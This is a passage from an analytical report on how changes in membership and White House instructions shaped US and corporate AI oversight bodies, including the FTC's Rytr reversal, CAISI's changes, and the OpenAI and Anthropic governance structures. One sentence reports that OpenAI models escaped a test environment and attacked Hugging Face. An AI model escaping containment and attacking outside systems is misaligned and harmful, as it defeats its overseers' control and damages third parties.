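A stable approval rate can also hide a shift. If companies learn that the new members are lenient, they may start submitting models they would once have held back. The board might still approve 40 per cent of applications while the typical risk of an approved model rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent. The archive should therefore record each model's estimated risk alongside the decision.

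## US AI oversight agencies after their members changed

In December 2025, new members of the FTC reconsidered a case that earlier members had decided and reached the opposite result on the same complaint and under the same statute. Researchers can rarely compare old and new members this way. California's privacy agency and the federal centre that tests AI models also changed course after people left, but those departures explain much less of the change.

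### Rytr and the old commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". In 2024 the FTC applied it to Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool with more than 40 uses, including emails, social media ads and customer reviews. When a subscriber typed a few words to request a review, the tool often returned a detailed one with specific claims unrelated to those words. Subscribers could generate as many reviews as they liked.

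The FTC published its complaint against Rytr on 25 September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a series of AI cases. The complaint charged that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that the service was unfair because it was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana). According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commission's three Democrats inferred that the tool's only likely use was to deceive customers, but they did not allege that anyone had published any of the reviews.

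Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC's Democratic commissioners approved an order that, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, banned the company from selling any review-writing service for 20 years. Rytr could keep its other tools. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, as they had in September.

A year later, Ferguson was the only one of the five commissioners left. Lina Khan had resigned, President Trump had dismissed the other two Democrats in March 2025, and Holyoak had also left. Ferguson was now chair, and the only other commissioner was Mark Meador, also a Republican. On 22 December 2025 they voted 2–0 to set the whole order aside.

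### Three readings of the same complaint

| Question | 2024 majority | 2024 dissents | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Rytr supply a means of deception? | Yes, because the tool's only likely use was writing fake reviews | No, because the tool had lawful uses and nobody alleged that Rytr knew of any deception | No, for the same reasons |
| Was substantial harm to consumers likely? | Yes, from a flood of fake reviews | Not without proof | The complaint did not show that any harm was likely |
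| Did the tool have real benefits? | Few or none | Yes, because it made writing a review easier | Yes, and almost every tool has both legal and illegal uses |
| Was action against Rytr in the public interest? | Yes | No, because it could discourage AI development and restrict speech | No, because it burdened innovation without protecting anyone |

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador described three situations in which courts or the commission had accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory. A supplier may give a shop deceptive advertising to pass on to customers, sell something that is deceptive by nature, or sell a product when it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. They thought the complaint came closest to the third situation, since Rytr's records showed how many reviews some people were generating. But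 the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using those reviews to deceive anyone.

They also repeated a comparison from Ferguson's dissent, that the majority's theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or smartphones. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the 2024 order left Rytr's general writing tools alone and banned only a service sold for writing reviews, whereas nobody sells pencils for that purpose. But the majority overstated its case when it denied that the service had honest uses. Someone who bought a kettle may want help describing it, and even according to the complaint, the tool could produce a first draft for the user to edit.

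Congress has defined unfairness more precisely than the invented AI board's term "unreasonable risk". A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. But the definition doesn't settle how much evidence is needed to call an injury "likely" before it happens. The Democrats were willing to infer likely injury from the tool's design and the number of reviews. Holyoak wrote that unfairness requires "proof – not speculation – of harm".

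### Was the reversal a membership-driven shift?

The Rytr case meets the three-part test more clearly than almost any other. Four of the five commissioners had changed while Section 5 stayed the same. We know how the old members would have decided because they had voted on the same complaint a year earlier. The FTC can reopen an order because the facts or the law have changed, or because the public interest requires it. Ferguson and Meador relied only on the public interest and cited no new evidence about Rytr.

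In 2024 the commissioners were deciding whether to bring and settle a case, while in 2025 they were deciding whether to cancel the settlement. Rytr agreed to both the settlement and its cancellation, so in 2025 nobody argued for keeping the order. The company also waived its right to a formal notice and 30 days to reply, which made the second decision quicker.

An ordinary change of president would have been enough to reverse the order without the dismissals of March 2025, though perhaps not in December. If the two dismissed Democrats had stayed and stood by their earlier votes, the three Republicans could still have set the order aside by three votes to two between Meador's arrival and Holyoak's departure. After she left, the vote would have been tied, and the order would have survived until another Republican arrived. The dismissals did mean that no commissioner was left to write a dissent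 defending the 2024 reading.

### The White House instruction

The main rival explanation is that the commissioners were following White House instructions. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its final orders and, "where appropriate", seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC also had to review investigations begun under President Biden, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The FTC first acted on the plan in the Rytr case, announcing that the 2024 order burdened innovation "in violation of" the president's policy.

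Ferguson had published his opinion ten months before the plan, when Biden was still president, so the plan cannot be the reason for it. The instruction also left the commissioners to decide which orders were an undue burden. The old majority could have reviewed the Rytr order and kept it after concluding that fake reviews hurt honest businesses. In the 2025 order, Ferguson and Meador called the burden on innovation undue because they had found no violation of Section 5.

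Their treatment of other AI cases fits this account. They cited with approval a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI "robot lawyer", as an example of holding firms to account for deceiving consumers about their AI. That order came in the last days of the Biden commission, so it would have been an obvious candidate for review too if the aim had been only to relieve AI companies. On the day of the Rytr decision, the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of its rule on consumer reviews.

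But the instruction probably explains why the FTC reopened the case at all. Hogan Lovells found that in 25 years the commission had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times, and nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it. Without the plan, Ferguson might have left the old settlement alone and declined to bring similar cases. The two causes are also harder to separate for Meador, who had not voted in 2024. The commission had only two members, so the reversal needed his vote as much as Ferguson's.

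It may become harder to tell members' own views from White House instructions. Since Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, a president can dismiss a commissioner who ignores an instruction. Trump also named Ferguson in October 2026 as one of the leaders of a new group that coordinates federal AI policy and reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The wording of Section 5 has not changed, so a later majority could return to the 2024 reading without asking Congress.

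### California's rules on automated decisions

California voters created a state privacy agency in 2020. Its statute requires the agency to write rules about people's rights to learn about and opt out of businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology", but doesn't define that term. The governor appoints two of the agency's five board members, including the chair. The attorney general, the state Senate's rules committee and the speaker of the state Assembly appoint one each. All five serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

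The board's first draft, in November 2023, defined the technology broadly enough to include software that only helps a person decide. A year later the board voted 4–1 to start formal rulemaking on a revised version. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had led the campaign for the 2020 ballot measure, voted no because he thought it went too far.

Vinhcent Le, a lawyer who had worked on discrimination by algorithms and helped shape the early drafts, left the board at the start of 2025. The speaker replaced him with Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Business groups complained about the cost of the rules, and a group of state legislators told the board it had no authority to regulate AI in general. In April Governor Gavin Newsom warned the board that the draft could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs. The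 board told its staff in May to narrow the rules, and on 24 July 2025 it adopted them by five votes to none.

| | Draft of November 2024 | Rules of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps a person decide | Covered if its output is a key factor in the decision | Covered only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, the person's decision |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Covered | Not covered |
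| Important decisions | Included insurance and criminal justice | Lending, housing, education, work and health care |

The draft would have covered software that scores job applicants for a recruiter who relies heavily on the scores. The final rules do not cover it as long as the recruiter understands the scores, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule them.

The statute stayed the same and the membership changed, so the case passes the first two parts of the test, but it probably fails the third. The new rules needed only three votes, so they would have passed even if Le had stayed and voted no. Members who had voted to go ahead with the broad draft in November also voted for the narrow one in July. If the change is divided between replacement and changes of mind, as in the example of the five-member body, most of it comes from the members who stayed.

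Le might still have persuaded his colleagues to concede less, since he knew the draft well and could have answered objections. But he would have had to outweigh the governor, the legislators and much of the state's technology industry. The November vote also only opened the draft to formal comment, so some members who voted for it may already have wanted narrower rules. If so, they changed their minds less than the two votes suggest.

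Newsom could also dismiss two of the five members, so the board may have taken his warning more seriously. The public votes cannot show whether the members gave way to this pressure or accepted the argument about costs.

The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology had until 1 January 2027 to comply. As a result, there is still little evidence of how the agency will interpret "substantially replace". Future members will have some freedom in deciding how carefully a recruiter must look at a score before the decision counts as human.

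### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The federal government's main civilian unit for testing AI models has a director and a small staff but no board. Companies voluntarily agree to let it test their models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

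Its history since 2025 mixes formal changes to its work, changes of director and instructions from the White House.

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary renames the institute CAISI and lists its duties | Formal re-tasking |
| April 2026 | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, and Chris Fall takes over | People |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department deletes an announcement about testing agreements | Instruction |
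| 2 June 2026 | An executive order gives other agencies the lead on classified cyber tests | Formal re-tasking |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments | Instruction |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting director | People |
| By October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Name |
| By November 2026 | Officials ask staff to report informally to a White House office | Instruction |

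The U.S. Department of Commerce openly and deliberately changed the centre's priorities in 2025. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre industry's main point of contact for testing and directed its national-security evaluations toward "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also required the centre to examine foreign rivals' models for hidden backdoors and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. Readers could learn of the change from this text without knowing anything about the centre's staff.

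The centre's current list of duties, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The events of 2026 therefore had little to do with the centre's founding text.

### Two directors and an order to stop publishing

Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, directed the centre for four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Nobody has pointed to a decision he made as director. His removal looks like a judgement about his loyalty, or at least his former employer, rather than about how he would have interpreted the centre's duties. Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him and stayed for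 three months. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, has been the centre's acting director since then.

The order to stop publishing came while Fall was director, but there is no sign that it was his idea. A Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes it to administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They told the centre to stop issuing assessments while the government carried out the executive order that Trump had just signed. White House officials had also made it withdraw an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was missing on 11 May, six days after the department announced the agreements.

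The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never mentions CAISI. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies can choose to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. CAISI's own duties cover unclassified evaluations, so the order did not contradict them. It added a classified system alongside the existing one, a case of layering that reduces the influence of CAISI's work.

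The halt in publication was only partial, although several press reports describe it as complete. By late November NIST was listing assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released after the order to stop. It also listed a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute and guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. In October Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

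Testing also continued out of public view. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July, citing two sources, that the centre was still testing frontier models as it always had. Paul Christiano, who had once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. However, the results were used less. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted access to them, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

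### Did new directors cause the change?

The duties stayed the same and the directors changed, but the case again fails the third part of the test, which requires that an earlier director would have kept publishing where Fall stopped. Burns might have wanted to, but Cairncross could have sent him the same instruction, and the White House had already shown how quickly it could remove him. Officials' power to instruct and dismiss the director explains the halt better than the director's own views do.

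A small budget may also explain the centre's low profile. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. With that funding, it would struggle to publish as much as the British institute under any director. But the budget does not explain why officials told it to withhold assessments it had already done.

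The Associated Press also reported on 8 November, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. No published example shows that they have. An informal arrangement would make such interference hard to detect, because neither the centre's list of duties nor NIST's organisation would need to change.

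The government has a reasonable case for some of these changes. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers choose their tools, and several agencies have more experience than NIST in handling classified information. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said in June that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Some people outside the government think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The executive order also rules out compulsory licensing, so it gives the security agencies no power to stop a model's release.

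Security is a less convincing reason for deleting the names of companies that had agreed to testing. Security could explain why the centre still reports on models from Z.ai, a Chinese company, since anyone can download and test them. But officials who wanted to spare American companies from criticism would also allow those reports. Publishing an equally detailed assessment of a downloadable American model would help to tell these motives apart.

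In August five Democratic senators requested an unclassified account of how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A House bill would write the centre's duties into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer replace them by issuing a press statement. In November Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the campaign group Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

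## How AI company boards and expert panels choose their members

Politicians choose the members of the FTC and of California's privacy agency, so voters know whom to blame if a new majority interprets a statute differently. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the bodies that are supposed to hold each company to its public mission choose their own successors. So does the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks. Outsiders appoint the members of two newer expert panels, one for the EU and one for the United Nations, for fixed terms.

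The table is current as of late 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Who chooses them | Term and removal | Who can amend the founding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | 11 | The existing directors | Yearly election, and removal by majority at any time, under the original bylaws | The directors, supervised by two state attorneys general |
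| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Oversee the safety and security of OpenAI's models | Foundation directors | The Foundation board | At the Foundation board's discretion | The Foundation board, after notifying California's attorney general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose company directors who will balance profit with humanity's long-term benefit | 5 intended | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | One year, under the 2023 rules | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large majority of stockholders alone |
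| Meta's Oversight Board | Protect freedom of expression through independent decisions on content | At least 11 | The board itself | Three years, renewable twice; removal only for breaking the code of conduct | The board, its trustees and Meta together |
| EU scientific panel | Advise on general-purpose AI and warn of systemic risks | 60 | The European Commission | Two years, renewable | EU lawmakers for the AI Act, the Commission for the detailed rules |
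| UN scientific panel | Assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy | 40 | The General Assembly | Three years | The General Assembly |

### Boards that choose their own successors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its bylaws, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity registry, made the directors the corporation's only members. A majority of them could elect new directors, remove any director without giving a reason, and rewrite the bylaws.

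Suppose the invented AI board filled its own vacancies by majority vote. Four of its seven members want a risk limit of 1 per cent, and three want 5 per cent. When one of the three leaves, the majority chooses a successor who agrees with it, and the split becomes five to two. Two more such departures make the board unanimous. The formula for the time to a majority does not apply here, because the minority never makes an appointment. Changes of government need not affect the board.

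The early majority is vulnerable only while it is four to three. If one of the four dies before any of the three leaves, the remaining members split three to three and may be unable to agree on a replacement. A member who retires on a known date can avoid this deadlock by voting on the successor before leaving. Once the majority is five to two, it can lose a member to death and still outvote the minority.

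When a board's members choose their own successors, ministers and investors can't influence the board through appointments. That is a good reason to use this method for a body that may have to stop a profitable product. But the founders' first few choices then matter far more than any later ones, and nobody outside the board can correct a bad choice at the next vacancy. The board's position can also shift without a dispute if each group of members picks successors slightly more lenient than itself.

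Outsiders may not notice when new members change a board's rules. When a president nominates a commissioner, senators question the candidate and opponents search old speeches. A board that chooses its own members usually issues a press release about the newcomer's career. If it also keeps its votes and minutes private, researchers cannot compare the newcomer's decisions with their predecessor's.

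### OpenAI before and after November 2023

According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 list three directors: Sam Altman (now its chief executive), Elon Musk, and an employee named Chris Clark. By 2017 they had added Greg Brockman, a co-founder, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity. Two years later the board had eight members, although Musk had left. The bylaws filed in 2017 allowed no more than seven, so the directors had presumably raised their own limit.

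By November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. According to *Non-profit motives*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside the company. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Fortune (2023) reported that they also removed Brockman, the board's chair, who had not known about the meeting. Their four votes out of six were enough, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote.

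OpenAI's rules protected the directors from investors but not from pressure by employees, most of whom threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Within days the directors agreed to take him back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, and Altman later rejoined. Of the 11 directors in late 2026, only Altman and D'Angelo had served before the dismissal.

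The old directors agreed to Altman's return themselves, so a change in membership did not cause it. It is harder to tell whether new members changed the board's later decisions. In 2025 the directors unanimously approved a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares in the business. Toner and McCauley might have voted against it, but OpenAI also needed far more money by then, and any board would have felt that pressure. Unlike in the FTC's Rytr case, there is no earlier vote on the same question to compare with.

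### Several versions of one mission

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 2015 committed it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to seeking to release that technology openly "when applicable". It did not mention AGI. By October 2025, OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development and distribution, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must therefore have amended its mandate in between. The original bylaws gave the directors a vote on any such amendment.

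Journalists paid more attention to the mission summary on OpenAI's yearly tax return. Willison (2026) traced the summary's wording from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | Change in the summary |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and help the world build safe AI |
| 2018 | The promise to share plans and capabilities openly disappears |
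| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | The AI it builds should be AI that "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that the word had been in every earlier filing. OpenAI did later delete it, and tax officials can use the summary in a tax return to judge whether a charity keeps to its purpose. But the return is not a founding document, and OpenAI filed the shorter version around the time it accepted new legal duties on safety, so the deletion is weak evidence of what its directors must now do.

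### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have become a separate charity working on health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, objected to the nonprofit's loss of control. OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 and completed the restructuring on 28 October.

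The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company and kept control of its board. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the Foundation and needs its written approval to change it. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees.
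- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release, even if the model's measured risk is within the permitted limit.
- The committee's chair, and within a year one other Foundation director, may not sit on the company's board.

The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors is weaker than it looks, because largely the same people sit on both boards. If they come to think mainly of the company when they sit on the Foundation's board, their power over the company means little. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, stresses this danger in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but it thought the outcome much better than the original proposal.

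The coalition also pointed out that shareholders can dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes had matched the shareholdings of October 2025, dismissing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required the support of about 90 per cent of the other shares. The Foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

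Dismissing Altman, as the board did in November 2023, has also become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an expert witness in a lawsuit Musk brought revealed that dismissing the chief executive now takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board, and Altman is the only employee among them, so six of the other eight would have to vote to dismiss him. The 2023 board would have met this threshold, since all three of its outside directors wanted Altman to go. The Foundation could also replace the company's directors first, which would take six of its 11 votes if it still decides by simple majority.

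### What changed on paper and what changed in practice

| Change at OpenAI | Kind of change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose moves from funding AI research to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity | Amendment of the mandate | The certificate and the attorneys general's documents |
| The mission outranks profit only on safety and security, not in all decisions | Formal rules of the new company | The agreements of October 2025 |
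| The chief executive becomes harder to dismiss | Bylaws | A court filing seven months later |
| Directors decide what counts as a "safety and security" issue | Reading | Almost nothing |
| The safety committee delays some models | Practice | A few sentences of testimony |

The phrase "safety and security" now matters more than the mission itself, because investors' interests do not count in decisions that fall under it. The phrase presumably covers how to supervise a model during testing, but it is unclear whether it covers which governments may buy the model. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

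Testifying in Musk's lawsuit, Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Critics at Not For Private Gain (2026) thought this ignored OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit has no laboratories.

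OpenAI's board created its safety committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and at first the committee could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the committee had also gained the power to delay releases. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. OpenAI has not published when or why the two requested delays happened.

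In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The public does not know whether the company had told the committee about earlier escapes. By July the Foundation had also added two chief executives from finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In early September the critics complained that the Foundation had still not named its second director from outside the company's board.

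On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano of CAISSI, the federal testing centre, to that seat. He also joined the safety committee. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions, so a board that chooses its own members can bring in a critic if it wants one. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

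If the committee now delays more models, Christiano's arrival will be only one possible cause, because the attack on Hugging Face could have made the existing members stricter.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, but it does not run the company or approve its models. Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the seven-member board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined it.

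NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to replace directors until a majority of the board wanted him to leave. If the trustees decide by majority, three of the five could replace four of the seven directors without waiting for any term to end. A small change in the trust's membership could therefore have a large effect on the company.

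The trustees have changed a good deal since the first five were announced in 2023. Those five included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, but both had left by the end of April 2024. The next trustee, Richard Fontaine, arrived in June 2025, so the trust was short of members for more than a year. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, joined in January 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health specialist and one of the original five, is now chair.

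Anthropic's existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Fontaine joined. Fontaine is an expert on national security and Cuéllar on law and international affairs, whereas Christiano had spent his career on the technical problem of controlling AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If so, the change might show in the directors it picks. But the trust does not publish its deliberations, so nobody can say whether Christiano would have chosen different directors.

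Critics worry more about who can override the trust. Lawyers who helped design it explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts that share at 85 per cent of voting power from November 2025, so holders of slightly more than 15 per cent could block a change.

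That figure predates Anthropic's preparations to go public. Under the prospectus it filed in autumn 2026, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still involved has one vote on how that company casts its votes. These votes do not elect the trust's directors, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

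The designers defend the override as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees, and they say Anthropic regards the trust as a modest experiment. Their defense is reasonable, particularly for a body that chooses its own members. If three trustees began choosing successors who ignored the mission, the other two could not stop them, and neither could a voter or a minister. But the people who can use the override have large financial interests in the company, and the trust exists partly to balance those interests. The override may also affect decisions without being used, because trustees who know about it may avoid provoking it.

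### Fixed terms and the formula

The formula for the time to a majority assumes that vacancies are evenly spaced and that an outside appointer fills them. None of these bodies fits those assumptions well. The table still applies the formula, using majorities of 31 out of 60 seats and 21 out of 40, and compares the result with how the seats actually fall vacant.

| Body | Seats | Term in years | Formula's answer in years | What would happen |
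|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, if nobody is renewed | 11 (the minimum) | 3 | 1.6 | The board picks the successors |
| Oversight Board, if everybody serves three terms | 11 | 9 | 4.9 | The same, but more slowly |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | 2 | 1.0 | All 60 terms end together |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 3 | 1.6 | All 40 terms end together |
| Anthropic's trust | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | Trustees pick the successors |
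| Anthropic's company board, after most founders leave | 7 | 3 | 1.7 | About a third of the seats come up each year |

The last row reflects a plan in the prospectus. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special voting share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Electing a new majority of four would then take two annual elections. This would slow down outside investors, but the trust could still remove the directors it elects at any time.

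OpenAI's Foundation board is not in the table because, under its original bylaws, every director stood for election each year and only the directors could vote. A majority could replace the other directors at any annual meeting, or remove and replace them sooner.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), members serve staggered terms, up to a maximum of three. Trustees oversee renewals. Facebook (2019), now Meta, gave the trustees power to remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for the member's content decisions.

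Meta helped choose the Oversight Board's members until 2023, when it withdrew and the board became solely responsible for choosing future members. Meta therefore helped select the people who went on to choose their own successors. This does not show that they favour Meta, since the first members had many reasons to show their independence. But a founder who wants lasting influence over a board that chooses its own members needs to influence only the early appointments.

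The terms are also less staggered than the charter suggests. In April 2023, 17 members who had joined the board in 2020 began their second terms on the same day. Any who serve a full third term must leave by the end of March 2029. If many stay until then, the board will have to replace a large part of its membership at once, and the people who choose the replacements would be choosing most of the next majority.

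### The EU and UN panels

The EU's scientific panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had appointed 60 experts to the panel. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members may not work for a provider of general-purpose models during their term, as employees or contractors, and must publish their interests.

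The European Commission has more power over the scientific panel than the AI Act's text suggests. According to the Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), it decides how many experts to appoint for each term, after consulting a board of national representatives, and sets the selection criteria in its call for applications. The US health secretary can similarly rewrite the qualifications for the vaccine committee. Unlike the European standards committees, the panel isn't open to anyone who persuades a national standards body to send them.

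The terms of all 60 panel members end in mid-2028, when the Commission could reappoint everyone or nobody. Most changes in the panel would therefore happen at once, and outsiders could easily see them. The present Commission's term runs until late 2029, so it will probably choose the panel twice. Its successor would first choose members in 2030.

The UN's panel has a narrower task. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the General Assembly created it in August 2025 to produce one yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. More than 2,600 people applied. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the General Assembly appointed 40 of them. The Inquirer reported that the United States complained about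 "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them.

Minkara gives the panel's term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. António Guterres's term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will hold the office at the next selection. The General Assembly can change the panel's mandate by passing another resolution, but it has 193 member states, which makes it hard for one government to control both the mandate's text and the panel's membership.

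Counting seats is probably less informative for this panel than for a board that votes on licences, because the panel's members write a report together. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can set up working groups. If the next panel draws different conclusions from the same studies, readers should be able to see this by comparing the two reports. If it gives more space to other studies instead, readers would need to check what each panel left out.

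## Limits on what new members can do

Some rules limit what a body may decide, whoever sits on it. These limits apply before a shift happens, while comparing two reports or two sets of decisions can reveal a shift only afterward. They have mattered more in the United States since Trump v. Slaughter. Congress can no longer require politically insulated leaders for most agencies, as Just Security notes, so it needs other ways to control how they apply its laws.

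The Congressional Research Service lists several limits Congress could impose. Congress could take back powers it gave to an agency, abolish the agency, or divide its work among others. It could require the Senate's consent for more junior officials. It could also add procedures, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general rules for how agencies do their work.

### A more exact mandate

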